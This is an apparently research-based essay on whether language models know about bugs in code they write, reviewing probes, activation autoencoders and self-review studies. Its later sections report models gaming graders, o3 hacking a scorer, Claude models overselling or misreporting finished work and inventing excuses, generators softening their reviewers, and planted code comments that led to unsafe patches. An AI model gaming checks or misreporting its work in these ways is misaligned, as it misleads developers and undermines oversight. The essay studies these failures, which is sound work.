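On BigCodeBench, the direction from single edits did worse than guessing. Choosing a better layer raised its score to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different ability from judging independent attempts at a task. A probe that passes the `page_count` test might therefore be of little use on code a model wrote from scratch.

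The table also fits the suspicion about authorship, since on BigCodeBench only the two sources whose right and wrong programs had different authors gave results above chance. But there is some evidence against this explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues had a Qwen model rewrite the damaged programs and added these versions to the pairs. This introduced a language model's style among the wrong programs, yet accuracy on BigCodeBench stayed at 19.0%.

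The results on HumanEval are more encouraging. They were well above chance for all four sources, including the two in which correct and incorrect code did not differ in authorship. For short, self-contained functions, the activations therefore probably carry some information about correctness, or about something closely related to it. These experiments covered only Python and small models, so they don't show how large frontier models behave.

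### Does the model use the signal?

Even a probe that tracks correctness perfectly would show only that a researcher can extract the information, not that the model uses it. Ribeiro and colleagues make this point, citing earlier work in which probes scored highly on properties that the model didn't use. The definition of awareness requires information that the model could use, so information that has no effect on anything the model writes would meet that definition only in a weak sense.

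The probe experiments above read activations without changing them, so they can't settle the question. Picking programs with a probe doesn't settle it either. Bui and colleagues improved the share of tasks solved by about 7% on average by showing the user the candidate that OPENIA scored highest, but an outside program made that choice, not the model.

To test for causation, the researcher could push the model's activations towards "correct" while it reads a flawed `page_count`, and see whether it stops reporting the problem. She could also push them towards "incorrect" while it reads the repaired version, and see whether it reports a problem that isn't there. She would need to compare the results with those of equally large pushes in random directions, since any large disturbance may change an answer. She would also have to check that the push doesn't simply make the word "incorrect" more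 likely, perhaps by asking the model something unrelated to code. The most convincing result would be a change in what the model does, such as adding a test with 101 items or replacing the division.

Experiments of this kind exist for other subjects. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed its activations at a single token of the prompt to represent a penalty for even numbers. This increased the share of odd answers more than a random change did. The edit concerned rewards but affected which numbers the model gave, so it can't have worked just by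 making certain words more likely.

### Turning activations into words

That experiment used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in ordinary sentences without any question to guide it. This addresses another weakness of probes, which return only a number. A low score for `page_count` wouldn't identify the dropped remainder, and the researcher must also decide in advance which property to probe for.

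It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations at one token and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this description and tries to recover the original numbers. If h stands for the original activations and ĥ for the reconstruction, training reduces

loss = average of |h − ĥ|².

By this standard, a description is good if it contains what the second copy needs to rebuild the activations. An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries of the text leading up to each token. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the verbalizer wrote several descriptions and training favoured those that led to better reconstructions. They measured progress as the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.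 This share is 0 if the reconstruction is always the average and 1 if it is perfect. It was between 0.3 and 0.4 after the first stage and rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 after the second.

The best-known results concern whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions showed signs of this on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes and other changes to real software projects. The figure was 16% in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, though Claude never mentioned a test there, and under 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

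To get these figures, the researchers turned the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript into descriptions, and counted the transcript if a grader found recognition of a test in at least one of them. Nobody can check the result against what the model actually represented, so the researchers tested whether the measure responded to changes in conditions. It mostly fell when they made the test prompts more realistic. It also rose and fell as expected when they pushed the activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. The measure therefore seems to track something real, but 26% isn't an estimate of how strongly the model suspected a test.

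For code review, the result shows that a model's activations can hold a fact about its coding task that it doesn't mention. Whether they hold facts about its bugs is a separate question, and the case studies in the paper are about other things. Two of them come fairly close:

- In one, a model called Claude Mythos Preview had instructions to avoid macros. It used one anyway and set a variable in its code named `No_macro_used` to true. The descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and treated the variable as a way to mislead it. None of this appeared in the model's own words.
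- In the other, Opus 4.6 used a calculating tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the answer was 491. It reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions indicated that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool. They referred to deception and to something being incorrect only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch at that point and had not planned to deceive.

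The second case shows how an NLA could help determine when information about a real bug appears in a model's activations. If the description at the token where the model writes `//` mentioned a lost remainder, that would suggest the activations contained this information as the model wrote the line. If the descriptions mentioned it only at the final report, the model might have found the error later.

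Such a description would need checking, because NLAs often make false statements. Training rewards the reconstruction as a whole and doesn't require each claim to be true. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Such false claims stayed about as common throughout training. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and so were claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens. The researchers also used other methods to confirm their findings, such as tracing which internal features contributed to the answer of 491.

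This kind of error would be a particular problem in code, because boundary mistakes are so common in functions like `page_count` that a description could mention one just because the function deals with pagination. The researcher would have to run the NLA on the repaired function too, as she would when questioning the model directly.

If the NLA's explanations don't mention a flaw, that is also weak evidence that the model is unaware of it. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, Claude said it recognised the test more often than the NLA's explanations showed signs of this. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from responses that were thousands of tokens long. Reading every token would take a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens to describe each one.

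### Recalling and rereading

If activations hold information about a flaw, the easiest way to get it would be to ask the model. But the model could answer correctly either by drawing on its earlier activations or by rereading the code.

Jack Lindsey's 2025 paper *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* distinguishes the two by a condition it calls grounding. A report about an internal state is grounded if it depends causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. One way to test this is to insert a pattern into the model's activations and ask the model about it. Lindsey found that models can sometimes report what such a pattern contains, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note. The pattern appears nowhere in the text, so the model can't have learned of it by rereading.

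A flaw in code is different because the model can reread the code. When a model says that `page_count` drops the last page, it could always have just worked this out from the text rather than recalled it. To show recall, a researcher would have to ask about something the finished code doesn't reveal, such as whether the model considered rounding up before it wrote `//`. Or she could change the model's activations for the code without changing the text, and see whether the model's account changes.

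The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In the rigged-tool case, the answer Opus 4.6 had computed earlier outweighed the tool's 492, so a model can draw on its earlier internal work. But Opus 4.6 didn't mention the conflict. It also didn't mention the reward for even numbers that was shaping its answers. So an internal state can affect what a model does without appearing in what it reports.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for using an NLA rather than a follow-up question to find out what a model represented at a particular moment. A question lets the model combine clues that it hadn't put together at the time, and it relies on the model to answer honestly. The NLA's verbalizer receives the activations from only one token, so the researchers expect it to be less able to make new inferences, though they describe this as speculation.

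OPENIA reads a model's activations while it writes code. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues showed their models finished programs, so their probes measure what a model computes when it reads code, whether or not it wrote that code.

A model can recall its earlier processing only while the conversation continues, because it can then use the activations of earlier tokens as it produces new ones. A new session carries over only text. The reviewer in OpenAI's guide starts from the diff, so it can only reread the code, even if the same model wrote it.

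This makes no difference for `page_count`, since the function contains everything needed to find the error. But suppose the generator had to read dates from another company's service and guessed that the day comes before the month. The code would look the same if the documentation had specified that order. Unless the generator mentions the guess, a reviewer in a new session would have to notice on its own that the date format needs checking.

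## What does a model say when asked to check its own code?

A developer usually can't read a model's activations, but she can ask the model whether its code is right. Asking is the test for case (c) in the `page_count` example, where the model names the error when asked. In two experiments from 2026, researchers showed models flawed code that those models had written. The models recognised about 79% of it as flawed in one experiment and 68% in the other. The researchers reported no false alarm rate for either experiment, so it is hard to say how much of this was real detection. In a third experiment, a model's judgement of the same code also depended on where in the conversation the code appeared.

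### Code with a proven overflow

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) tested whether five models could recognise security flaws in their own code. Blain and Noiseux, who founded the company Cobalt AI, identified the flaws with their own analysis tool, COBALT. Each model wrote 50 programs, such as a C function that reads n integers and returns them as an array. COBALT flagged 162 of the 250 programs and also produced a mathematical proof for 90 of those 162.

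A typical flawed line reserves memory:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

An integer usually takes 4 bytes, so this line requests 4n bytes. If the computer stores the result as a 32-bit number, anything from 2³² upwards wraps around and starts again from zero. COBALT first searches the code for lines like this one that have no check on n. It then uses a solver called Z3 to find out whether any 32-bit value of n satisfies

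(4 × n) mod 2³² < n,

where "mod 2³²" stands for the wrapping around. One solution is n = 2³⁰ + 1. Four times this number is 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4. The program would then reserve 4 bytes for more than a billion integers and write far past the end of them.

This proves that the multiplication can wrap around for some value of n, but not that n can reach that value when the program runs, because another part of the program may limit it. The formula also assumes 32-bit sizes, and the same n would cause no wraparound on most current computers, which use 64-bit sizes. Blain and Noiseux built attacks for seven selected findings, and six worked. Still, a model that approved one of the 90 programs might sometimes have had a good reason.

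The researchers asked each model for a security review of the programs it had written. This covered 89 of the 90 programs, because a request for the other one timed out.

| Model | Programs reviewed | Recognised as vulnerable | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17 | 17 | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 | 14 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 14 | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 13 | 32% |
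| GPT-4o | 18 | 12 | 33% |
| All five | 89 | 70 | 21% |

With fewer than 20 programs per model, the differences between models are uncertain. GPT-4o, for example, recognised only two fewer programs than Gemini.

The bigger problem is that Blain and Noiseux included no sound code. A model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 89 out of 89, so Mistral Large's perfect score could reflect careful reading or a habit of flagging everything. The paper also doesn't print the review question or explain whether a review had to name the overflow, so a model may have got credit for reporting a different problem.

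Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models have the security knowledge but don't apply it while writing. Consistent with this, when they repeated the 50 requests with an instruction to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow, the share of flawed programs fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and memory allocation hardly improved. If the models did recognise the overflows in review, asking afterwards brought out information that an instruction beforehand did not. Confirming that they recognised them would require running the same test on repaired programs.

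### Five divided by two

Reviewing is easier if the model has a correct program to compare with, as it did in *Articulate but Wrong* (Reddy, Lolla and Sanku, 2026). The researchers asked 11 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to convert 60 short functions from Python 2 to Python 3. Twenty of the functions contained a trap, where an obvious conversion would run without errors but return different results. Another 20 used features that Python 3 had renamed or removed, and the last 20 needed no conversion. Each model converted every function under three versions of the instructions, for a total of 1,980 conversions.

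Division was the most common trap. Take a function that halves a number:

```python
def half(n):
    return n / 2
```

In Python 2, dividing one whole number by another with `/` discards the remainder, so `half(5)` returns 2. In Python 3 it returns 2.5. The task is to preserve the function's old behaviour, so the model has to replace `/` with `//`. `//` is correct here, although it caused the error in `page_count`.

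Reddy and colleagues ran every conversion and compared its results with the original's. In the trap group, 262 of 660 conversions (39.7%) changed the function's behaviour, compared with 7.0% in the group that needed no conversion. Division and other number problems accounted for 207 of the 262.

In a separate request, each model then received the old function and its own conversion, without being told who wrote it, and had to answer YES or NO to whether the two behaved the same. The models answered YES for 83 of the 262 changed functions (31.7%). The paper gives the models code names and reports percentages, which were used to calculate the counts in this table.

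| Model | Changed functions | Endorsed by the same model | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| M4 | 22 | 18 | 82% |
| M2 | 35 | 27 | 77% |
| M8 | 23 | 6 | 26% |
| M6 | 34 | 7 | 21% |
| M3, M5, M7, M9, M10 and M11 together | 123 | 0 | 0% |

Few of these models are close to the 31.7% average. Three made 70 of the 83 endorsements, and six made none. (Reddy and colleagues report five models with no misses, but their per-model results show six.) A model's miss rate had little to do with how often it made mistakes. For example, M5 changed the most functions, 39 of 60, and endorsed none of them.

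A miss rate of zero could again come from a model that rejects everything. Ruling this out requires the model's specificity, the share of faithful conversions it accepts (100% minus the false alarm rate). Reddy and colleagues say they analyse specificity but report no figure for it. Readers could calculate it from the published logs of 1,979 reviews, which include reviews of faithful conversions.

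Some of the endorsements may also reflect a looser standard for what counts as a faithful conversion. In Python 2, `half(4)` returns 2, but after a careless conversion to Python 3 it returns 2.0. The numbers are equal but have different types, and a program that uses the result as a position in a list would crash. Reddy and colleagues count this as a change. If they had compared only the numbers, about 26.7% of the functions would have counted as changed, so roughly 86 of the 262 changes concern the type alone. A model that endorsed such a conversion may have detected the difference and classed it as harmless. The paper doesn't show how many of the 83 endorsements were of this kind.

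### YES first, reasons later

Reddy and colleagues quote three of M1's endorsements, all of which open with YES. In one, M1 correctly explains that `/` does integer division on whole numbers in Python 2 and ordinary division in Python 3, which is enough to show that the answer should be NO. But it then concludes, "Since the candidate code uses the same division operator, the behavior remains the same".

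M1 was probably not trying to hide the change, since it described what caused it. A simpler explanation is that M1 wrote YES before giving its reasons. Once a language model has written YES, it is more likely to continue with an argument for YES, even if the facts in that argument support the opposite answer. The other two quoted endorsements are plainer mistakes, because in them M1 claims that division works the same way in both versions. M1 may have failed to connect the rule to the function.

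If the problem is that the verdict comes before the reasons, asking for the reasons first should help. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested this on hardware designs, which engineers also write as code. Putting the reasons first raised the accuracy of three models by an average of 8 percentage points. When the verdict still came first, an instruction to trace the logic step by step tripled the length of the answers, but accuracy fell by a percentage point. In 15 reviews of sound designs, a model gave a verdict and then contradicted it in its explanation.

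These models mostly erred by rejecting sound designs, whereas M1 erred by accepting faulty conversions. Putting the reasons first therefore seems to do more than make a model stricter. Similarly, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that, outside code, models judged answers less consistently when told not to explain themselves first.

However, the model may already have an answer before it writes any reasons. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that probes could predict a model's final answer from its activations before the chain of thought began. These probes were built by subtracting averages, as were the better correctness probes for code. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed the answer, and the model sometimes made up facts to support the new one. Asking for reasons first therefore gives the model a chance to change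 its verdict, but doesn't guarantee that the verdict depends on those reasons.

### When the test includes sound code

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) measured a false alarm rate, and its results show what can be hidden when a study leaves one out. Jin and Chen collected more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a flawed program. The programs came from existing benchmarks, not from the models under test. Five models judged whether each program met its requirements, under three sets of instructions. The first asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and, if the answer was no, a corrected program. The verdict came first in all three.

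The table shows the results on HumanEval, with the miss rate followed by the false alarm rate.

| Model | Yes or no only | With an explanation | With an explanation and a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% / 26.2% | 0% / 58.5% | 0% / 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% / 26.2% | 1.2% / 34.1% | 0.6% / 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% / 25.6% | 7.3% / 23.2% | 5.5% / 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% / 57.3% | 6.7% / 86.6% | 6.1% / 84.1% |
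| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7% / 35.9% | 14.6% / 31.1% | 4.9% / 48.8% |

When GPT-4o had to explain its verdict, it caught every flawed program but also rejected more than half of the correct ones. In a test with only flawed code, it would have had a perfect score. The perfect scores of Mistral Large and of the six models in the Python experiment could hide a similar tendency to reject correct code.

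Asking for more detail mainly made most of these models reject more programs, both correct and flawed. This is a little surprising, since the explanation came after the verdict. Perhaps a request for a fix suggests that there is something to fix. When Mistral Small had to explain its verdict, it instead missed more flaws and raised fewer false alarms.

Jin and Chen also classified the reasons that the models gave for 4,190 mistaken rejections. In 48.2% of them, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without naming an input that would make the program fail. In another 13.2%, it claimed an error at a boundary, like a reviewer that warns of a rounding problem in the repaired `page_count`. In 14.1%, it invented a requirement.

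A developer can catch some of these mistakes by asking the model for an input that makes the program fail. If the model claims that the repaired function returns the wrong number of pages for 101 items, she can run it and see that it correctly returns 11. Jin and Chen propose a related filter, which runs both the original program and the model's fix against tests before anyone acts on a rejection.

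### The same patch in three places

Reddy and colleagues asked for each review in a separate request. Many developers instead ask the coding agent to check its work in the same conversation, which is more convenient. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this makes a difference. It defines the bias as a model's tendency to judge an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation implies that the model took it. The action can be a patch, which is a set of changes to existing code.

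A conversation with a model consists of alternating turns by the user and the model. Khullar and colleagues compared three formats:

- In the baseline, the patch appears in the user's message at the start of a new conversation, with a request to rate it.
- In the same-turn format, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single response.
- In the previous-turn format, the patch appears as the model's earlier response, and the user then asks for a rating.

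Because they compared ratings of the same patch, a general preference for the model's own coding style can't explain the differences.

In the test of correctness, models wrote patches for issues from the SWE-bench benchmark. The researchers had picked issues that a weaker model failed to solve. They ran each project's tests to see which patches worked, and asked the models to rate how correct each patch was on a ten-point scale.

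They measured the quality of these ratings by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Like Gekhman and colleagues' K, AUROC is the share of pairs ranked in the right order, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here each pair has one correct and one wrong patch, and a tie counts as half.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. If each of 10 correct patches were compared with each of 10 wrong ones, the wrong patch would have the higher rating in about 1, 8 and 11 of the 100 pairs, respectively. Compared with a new conversation, the other two formats raised the ratings of wrong patches more than those of correct ones, which made the two groups harder to tell apart.

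The 0.99 may somewhat overstate how well GPT-5 judges patches. The patches were for different issues, so a model could do well partly by recognising which issues were hard, as the OPENIA probe probably did. That wouldn't explain why the AUROC fell, though, because all three formats used the same issues.

With an AUROC of 0.89, the ratings are still quite informative. As with the GD gap, though, ratings can rank patches well and still lead to bad decisions. If the ratings of wrong patches rise from 3 to 6, a reviewer that approves everything above 5 will approve them all, even if correct patches get a 9.

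Khullar and colleagues also tested whether a model would approve its own unsafe patches. They planted comments in the code that appeared to come from the project's maintainers and called for unsafe practices, such as building database commands in a way that attackers can exploit. They then asked the model whether to approve the patches in which it had followed these comments. In one setting, presenting the patch as the model's own work made approval five times as likely as in the baseline. This ratio doesn't show how many unsafe patches were approved, and the test included no safe patches, so it can't show whether the stricter baseline would also reject those.

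In a new conversation, ratings differed by at most about half a point out of 10 depending on whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. The bias was also much weaker when another model had written the patch shown as the reviewer's earlier response. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 in both formats that presented them as its own. A company that tests its reviewer on a fixed collection of other people's code could therefore miss the problem.

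Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger budget for hidden reasoning didn't consistently shrink its bias in rating security risks. This makes it doubtful that writing the reasons first would be enough to correct for self-attribution, though Khullar and colleagues didn't test that order directly. They also note that their conversations were short and simple, so the size of the effect in a long coding session is unknown.

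### Errors in the model's own turn

Earlier experiments had found a similar effect outside code. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own response, then let the model continue without asking it to check anything. In one example, the error was that 1 + 1 is 3. The model corrected the claim when it came from the user, but when the claim appeared in its own response, the model ended its response without correcting it.

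Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's turn) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's turn).

The average blind spot for 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering was 64.5%. A model would have a blind spot of that size if it reached the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 28.4% of the time after its own (1 − 28.4/80).

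Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Like M1's YES, this shows how much the first word can influence what follows. Tsui also found a direction in the activations of two smaller models that distinguished errors in the model's turn from errors in the user's turn. Pushing the activations along this direction led the models to correct more of their own errors. The probes for code correctness lacked this kind of causal test, although Tsui's test concerns whose turn contains the error rather than the error itself.

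Tsui had planted these errors, and the results for real ones were much weaker. When models saw their own mistakes in mathematics and factual answers presented as somebody else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. So the models couldn't correct most of these mistakes, whether presented as their own or as somebody else's, perhaps because they lacked the necessary information. A new conversation may not help much with such mistakes.

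*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested fresh-context review, in which a model reviews work in a new session without the conversation that produced it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 10 pieces of code, 10 technical documents and 10 presentation scripts, and five errors were then planted in each. The same model looked for the errors in four ways, and the table gives the F1 score for each way.

| Type of review | F1 |
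|---|---|
| New session, only the finished work | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| New session, the work and the original request | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

The new session clearly beat a second review in the same session, but its small lead over a single review in the same session could easily be chance. On code alone, the scores were 40.7% and 37.0%, and Song didn't test that difference. An earlier version of the paper claimed a clear advantage over a single review, but Song withdrew the claim after finding that one run's results might not be genuine model output.

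These results contradict those of Khullar and colleagues less than they seem to. Song planted the errors, whereas self-attribution bias is strongest for work that the model really produced. Also, the reviews in the original session were in Korean and those in new sessions were in English, while the scoring program compared both with descriptions in Korean. This could have favoured either set of reviews.

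### A general question or a specific one?

The evidence so far favours asking the model to check its code in a new session and to give its reasons before its verdict. It is less clear whether a specific question, such as *Can this multiplication overflow?*, works better than a general one.

What a reviewer looks for can affect how it reads a program. *SPLASH* (2026) compares the probability that a model gives each token of a program under two instructions, one to review its security and the other to review its style. If a careful security reviewer would have put a check before a line that reserves memory, the unguarded line is less probable under the security instruction than under the style instruction. The method can therefore point to something missing from the code. It requires access to the model's token probabilities, which a developer who only sees the model's answers doesn't have.

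Some evidence also comes from asking models about flaws before they write the code. Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, asked models to write themselves warnings about possible security problems before starting a task. This reduced the targeted flaws by only 1.9% on average, but by 12.4% for GPT-4o. The best warnings named the weakness, explained how it could arise in that task and described how to avoid it. Smaller models improved less reliably, and some did slightly worse when their warnings were poor.

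None of this shows that a specific question improves a model's review of its own finished code. Blain and Noiseux asked about security, and Reddy and colleagues asked about one precise property while supplying the original function, but neither team tried a more general question on the same programs. The Python results do show that a specific question isn't enough, since M1 answered wrongly every time its conversion had changed the function.

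Incidental details of a prompt's wording can also affect the review. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) reports that models missed more vulnerabilities when the prompt mentioned a benefit of marking code as safe, such as keeping work moving through a company's pipeline. This happened even with simple flaws, which four models detected about 91% of the time under neutral wording. Mentioning the danger of a security breach made little difference. A developer who adds that a release is waiting for the review may therefore get a more lenient review.

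For `page_count`, a reasonable compromise would be to ask the model to work out the result for several list lengths and then decide whether the function is correct. This request doesn't imply there is an error, and it puts the reasoning before the verdict. It may still fail if the model picks only 10, 20 and 100 items. Adding "including lengths that don't fill the last page" would solve that problem, but somebody who thinks of adding it has almost found the flaw.

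### OpenAI's review prompt

The instructions in OpenAI's guide follow some of this advice. Khullar and colleagues' results support using a new session for code the same model wrote. The phrase "another engineer" probably adds little, because naming a different author hardly changed the ratings once the patch was in a new conversation.

The prompt also requires the model to list its findings before its overall verdict. This is close to the order that worked in *RTLReviewBench*, except that each finding has a short title before its explanation. The model may therefore commit to a claim such as "Last page missing" before giving reasons for it. The order of the visible answer may matter less if the model has already reasoned at length in a hidden chain of thought, but this would need a separate test.

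The question is broad, covering correctness, performance, security, maintainability and developer experience, though it is limited to issues that a developer can act on. The guide doesn't compare this wording with any other. There also seems to be no published experiment in which a model reviews its own code in a new session, answers a specific question and gives its reasons before its verdict, with enough sound code included to measure false alarms.

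## Why do models leave known flaws out of their reports when nobody asks?

In the experiments described so far, someone asked the model whether its code was right. In ordinary use, a developer requests a change and reads the final report without asking about flaws, so she learns of one only if the model volunteers it. A model that admits when asked that `page_count` drops the last page may have written "Added pagination. All tests pass." a minute earlier.

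### Overselling on large tasks

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt argues that current models oversell their work, often downplay or omit problems, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. He saw this mostly on large, difficult tasks whose results a program can't easily check. His evidence comes mainly from his own use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often with agents working for a long time without a person involved. He expects people who work closely with a model on typical coding tasks to see less of this behaviour.

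In several of Greenblatt's examples, the model admitted a problem as soon as he asked:

- A model used an existing script to set up new development machines. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the model said the task was done. When Greenblatt found that the machines didn't work and asked about it, the model acknowledged the failure.
- Another model built a set of questions that were meant to take several steps to answer, but the questions gave away the result of one of the steps. Asked to show some of the data, it presented a neatly formatted sample without comment. Asked whether there were any issues, it immediately named the problem.
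- Opus 4.5 had to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets the program do other work while it waits. It added asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. The report called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. Asked whether it had actually made the conversion, the model said it hadn't.

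Like the report for `page_count`, the third report was accurate about the code but left out what the developer most needed to know.

These are anecdotes, and Greenblatt doesn't count how often such questions produce false alarms. He notes that models sometimes take a request to look for issues as a hint that there is one. Once, a model repeatedly asked him where the issue was when there was none. This tendency could explain some admissions, but it seems unlikely to explain the one about the failed script, because the errors were in the output the model had received.

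Greenblatt says he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, but one of his examples comes close. He set up his software so that a model could stop only after writing a fixed statement that it had finished the task and completed a checklist. The model sometimes wrote the statement without having done both.

### Reviewers that believe the write-up

Greenblatt finds that a separate reviewer helps, giving a reasonable picture in fairly straightforward cases if he tells it to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions. But a misleading write-up can still convince the reviewer that the generator has achieved something it hasn't. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. When the generator launched the reviewer itself, it sometimes wrote instructions that made the review less critical.

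Reviewers' ratings could also be a surprisingly poor guide to progress, partly because runs in which the model cheated accomplished less but looked better. Greenblatt estimates that instructions and checks tailored to his own tasks solved about 80% of one part of the problem and about 50% of another.

Models can also leave out flaws in work they didn't do themselves. Greenblatt asked one model to merge several attempts at raising a score and to describe how they differed. One attempt had raised its score by cheating. The model's summary included enough detail for a careful reader to work this out, but didn't say it outright. When he asked, the model immediately said there was cheating, but by then he had wasted time on the merged version. The attempts came from other runs, so a tendency to protect its own work can't fully explain the omission.

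The reviewer in OpenAI's guide is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't receive the generator's final report. Comments in the code could still mislead it.

### Do models admit mistakes when asked?

In a reply to Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* on the forum LessWrong, an employee of an AI company accepted that models misrepresent their work in this way, and had come to think it was more common than before. But the employee argued that current models don't strategically cover up mistakes and "will generally admit to them when asked directly". Greenblatt agreed that models generally admit mistakes when asked. He also mostly agreed, with less confidence, that they don't strategically cover them up.

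Another commenter pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. In one case, a user asked why a subtask was taking so long. The subtask had never started, but the model invented technical details and said checking would delay the work. In another, it didn't admit a problem the first time the user asked. The employee replied that early versions had concealed mistakes in rare cases, but believed the final version no longer did. According to Anthropic, the examples came from versions saved at various points in training, so they don't show how often the released model does this.

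In replies about everyday coding, one user of Opus 4.6 wrote that several times a week the model broke something and then called the newly failing test a "pre-existing failure", almost never checking whether the test had failed before. Another commenter found that Opus 4.7, released a few days after the post, was less likely to do only part of a task.

Greenblatt had given a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks similarly hard for the models of that time, and a 45% chance that they would be virtually eliminated. He thought they would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about the quality of the work.

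### METR's question to o3

Models already showed signs in 2025 that they would disavow their own behaviour when asked. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) how models exploited the code that scored their work. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a loophole in the scoring, without doing the task as intended.

In one test, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring code had already calculated the correct answer for comparison. o3's program searched the running software for that answer and returned it. The program also disabled a step the scorer needed to time it correctly, so it appeared almost infinitely fast.

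METR then asked o3 whether what it had planned or done was in line with "the user's intention in this task". o3 answered "no" in all 10 trials. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its exploits did fit the user's intentions, so the question doesn't always produce a "no". But METR gives no results for the same question about honest solutions.

o3 hadn't hidden what it was doing, however. A note in its code explained that the program would simply return the precomputed answer if it could find it. METR found that the models generally described their exploits openly, both in their output and in their chains of thought. Nor did recognising the problem prevent it. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference.

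Opus 4.6 also admitted cheating when Greenblatt asked, but its write-ups often disclosed less than o3's notes. For example, models working on software attacks sometimes simulated parts of an attack and presented the result as a full success. These findings don't show that newer models disclose less, because METR and Greenblatt used different tasks and neither counted how often the models reported a problem without being asked.

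### Is a warning in the code a report?

Some models put a warning in the code and deliver the code anyway. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) compared seven tools, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, which were already old when the paper appeared in May. Each tool wrote Python programs for 81 requests that tend to lead to security flaws. A code scanner and GPT-4o found at least one vulnerability in 73% to 90% of the programs, depending on the tool.

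One program carried the comment "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" Others turned on debug mode, which can let an attacker run code on the server, and included a comment that it should be turned off for production. Debug mode accounted for roughly 260 of the 995 vulnerabilities in the study, but Morkonda and colleagues don't say how many of these came with a comment.

Whether such a comment counts as a report depends on what the developer reads. Anyone who reads the diff, including an AI reviewer, can see it, and in that respect it is better than a note in the chain of thought. But a developer who reads only "Added login page. All tests pass." will miss it. Any measurement of disclosure therefore has to specify where a warning must appear to count. To be useful, a warning also has to explain the problem. In `page_count`, the developer would learn almost nothing from "may need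 changes for production", but she would know what to fix if the warning said "drops a partial last page".

Such a comment is also weaker evidence of awareness than it seems. Programming tutorials often place warnings next to insecure examples, so a model could reproduce both without assessing the program itself. A researcher could test this by checking whether the model writes the same warning next to secure versions of the code.

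Morkonda and colleagues suggest that security warnings in a standard format might help, but they think it is unrealistic to rely on developers to notice a comment about debug mode. They would rather have the model leave debug mode off and add a comment explaining how to turn it on. This is better than a warning because the safe version is so easy to write.

### Measured rates

Anthropic runs two tests that come close to measuring unprompted disclosure in coding work. In one, the model summarises a ready-made transcript of a coding session with several failures that a user would probably miss, such as tests that didn't pass. In a guide to the system card (the developer's published report on capabilities and safety) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Digital Applied (2026) puts the rate of dishonest summaries at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6.

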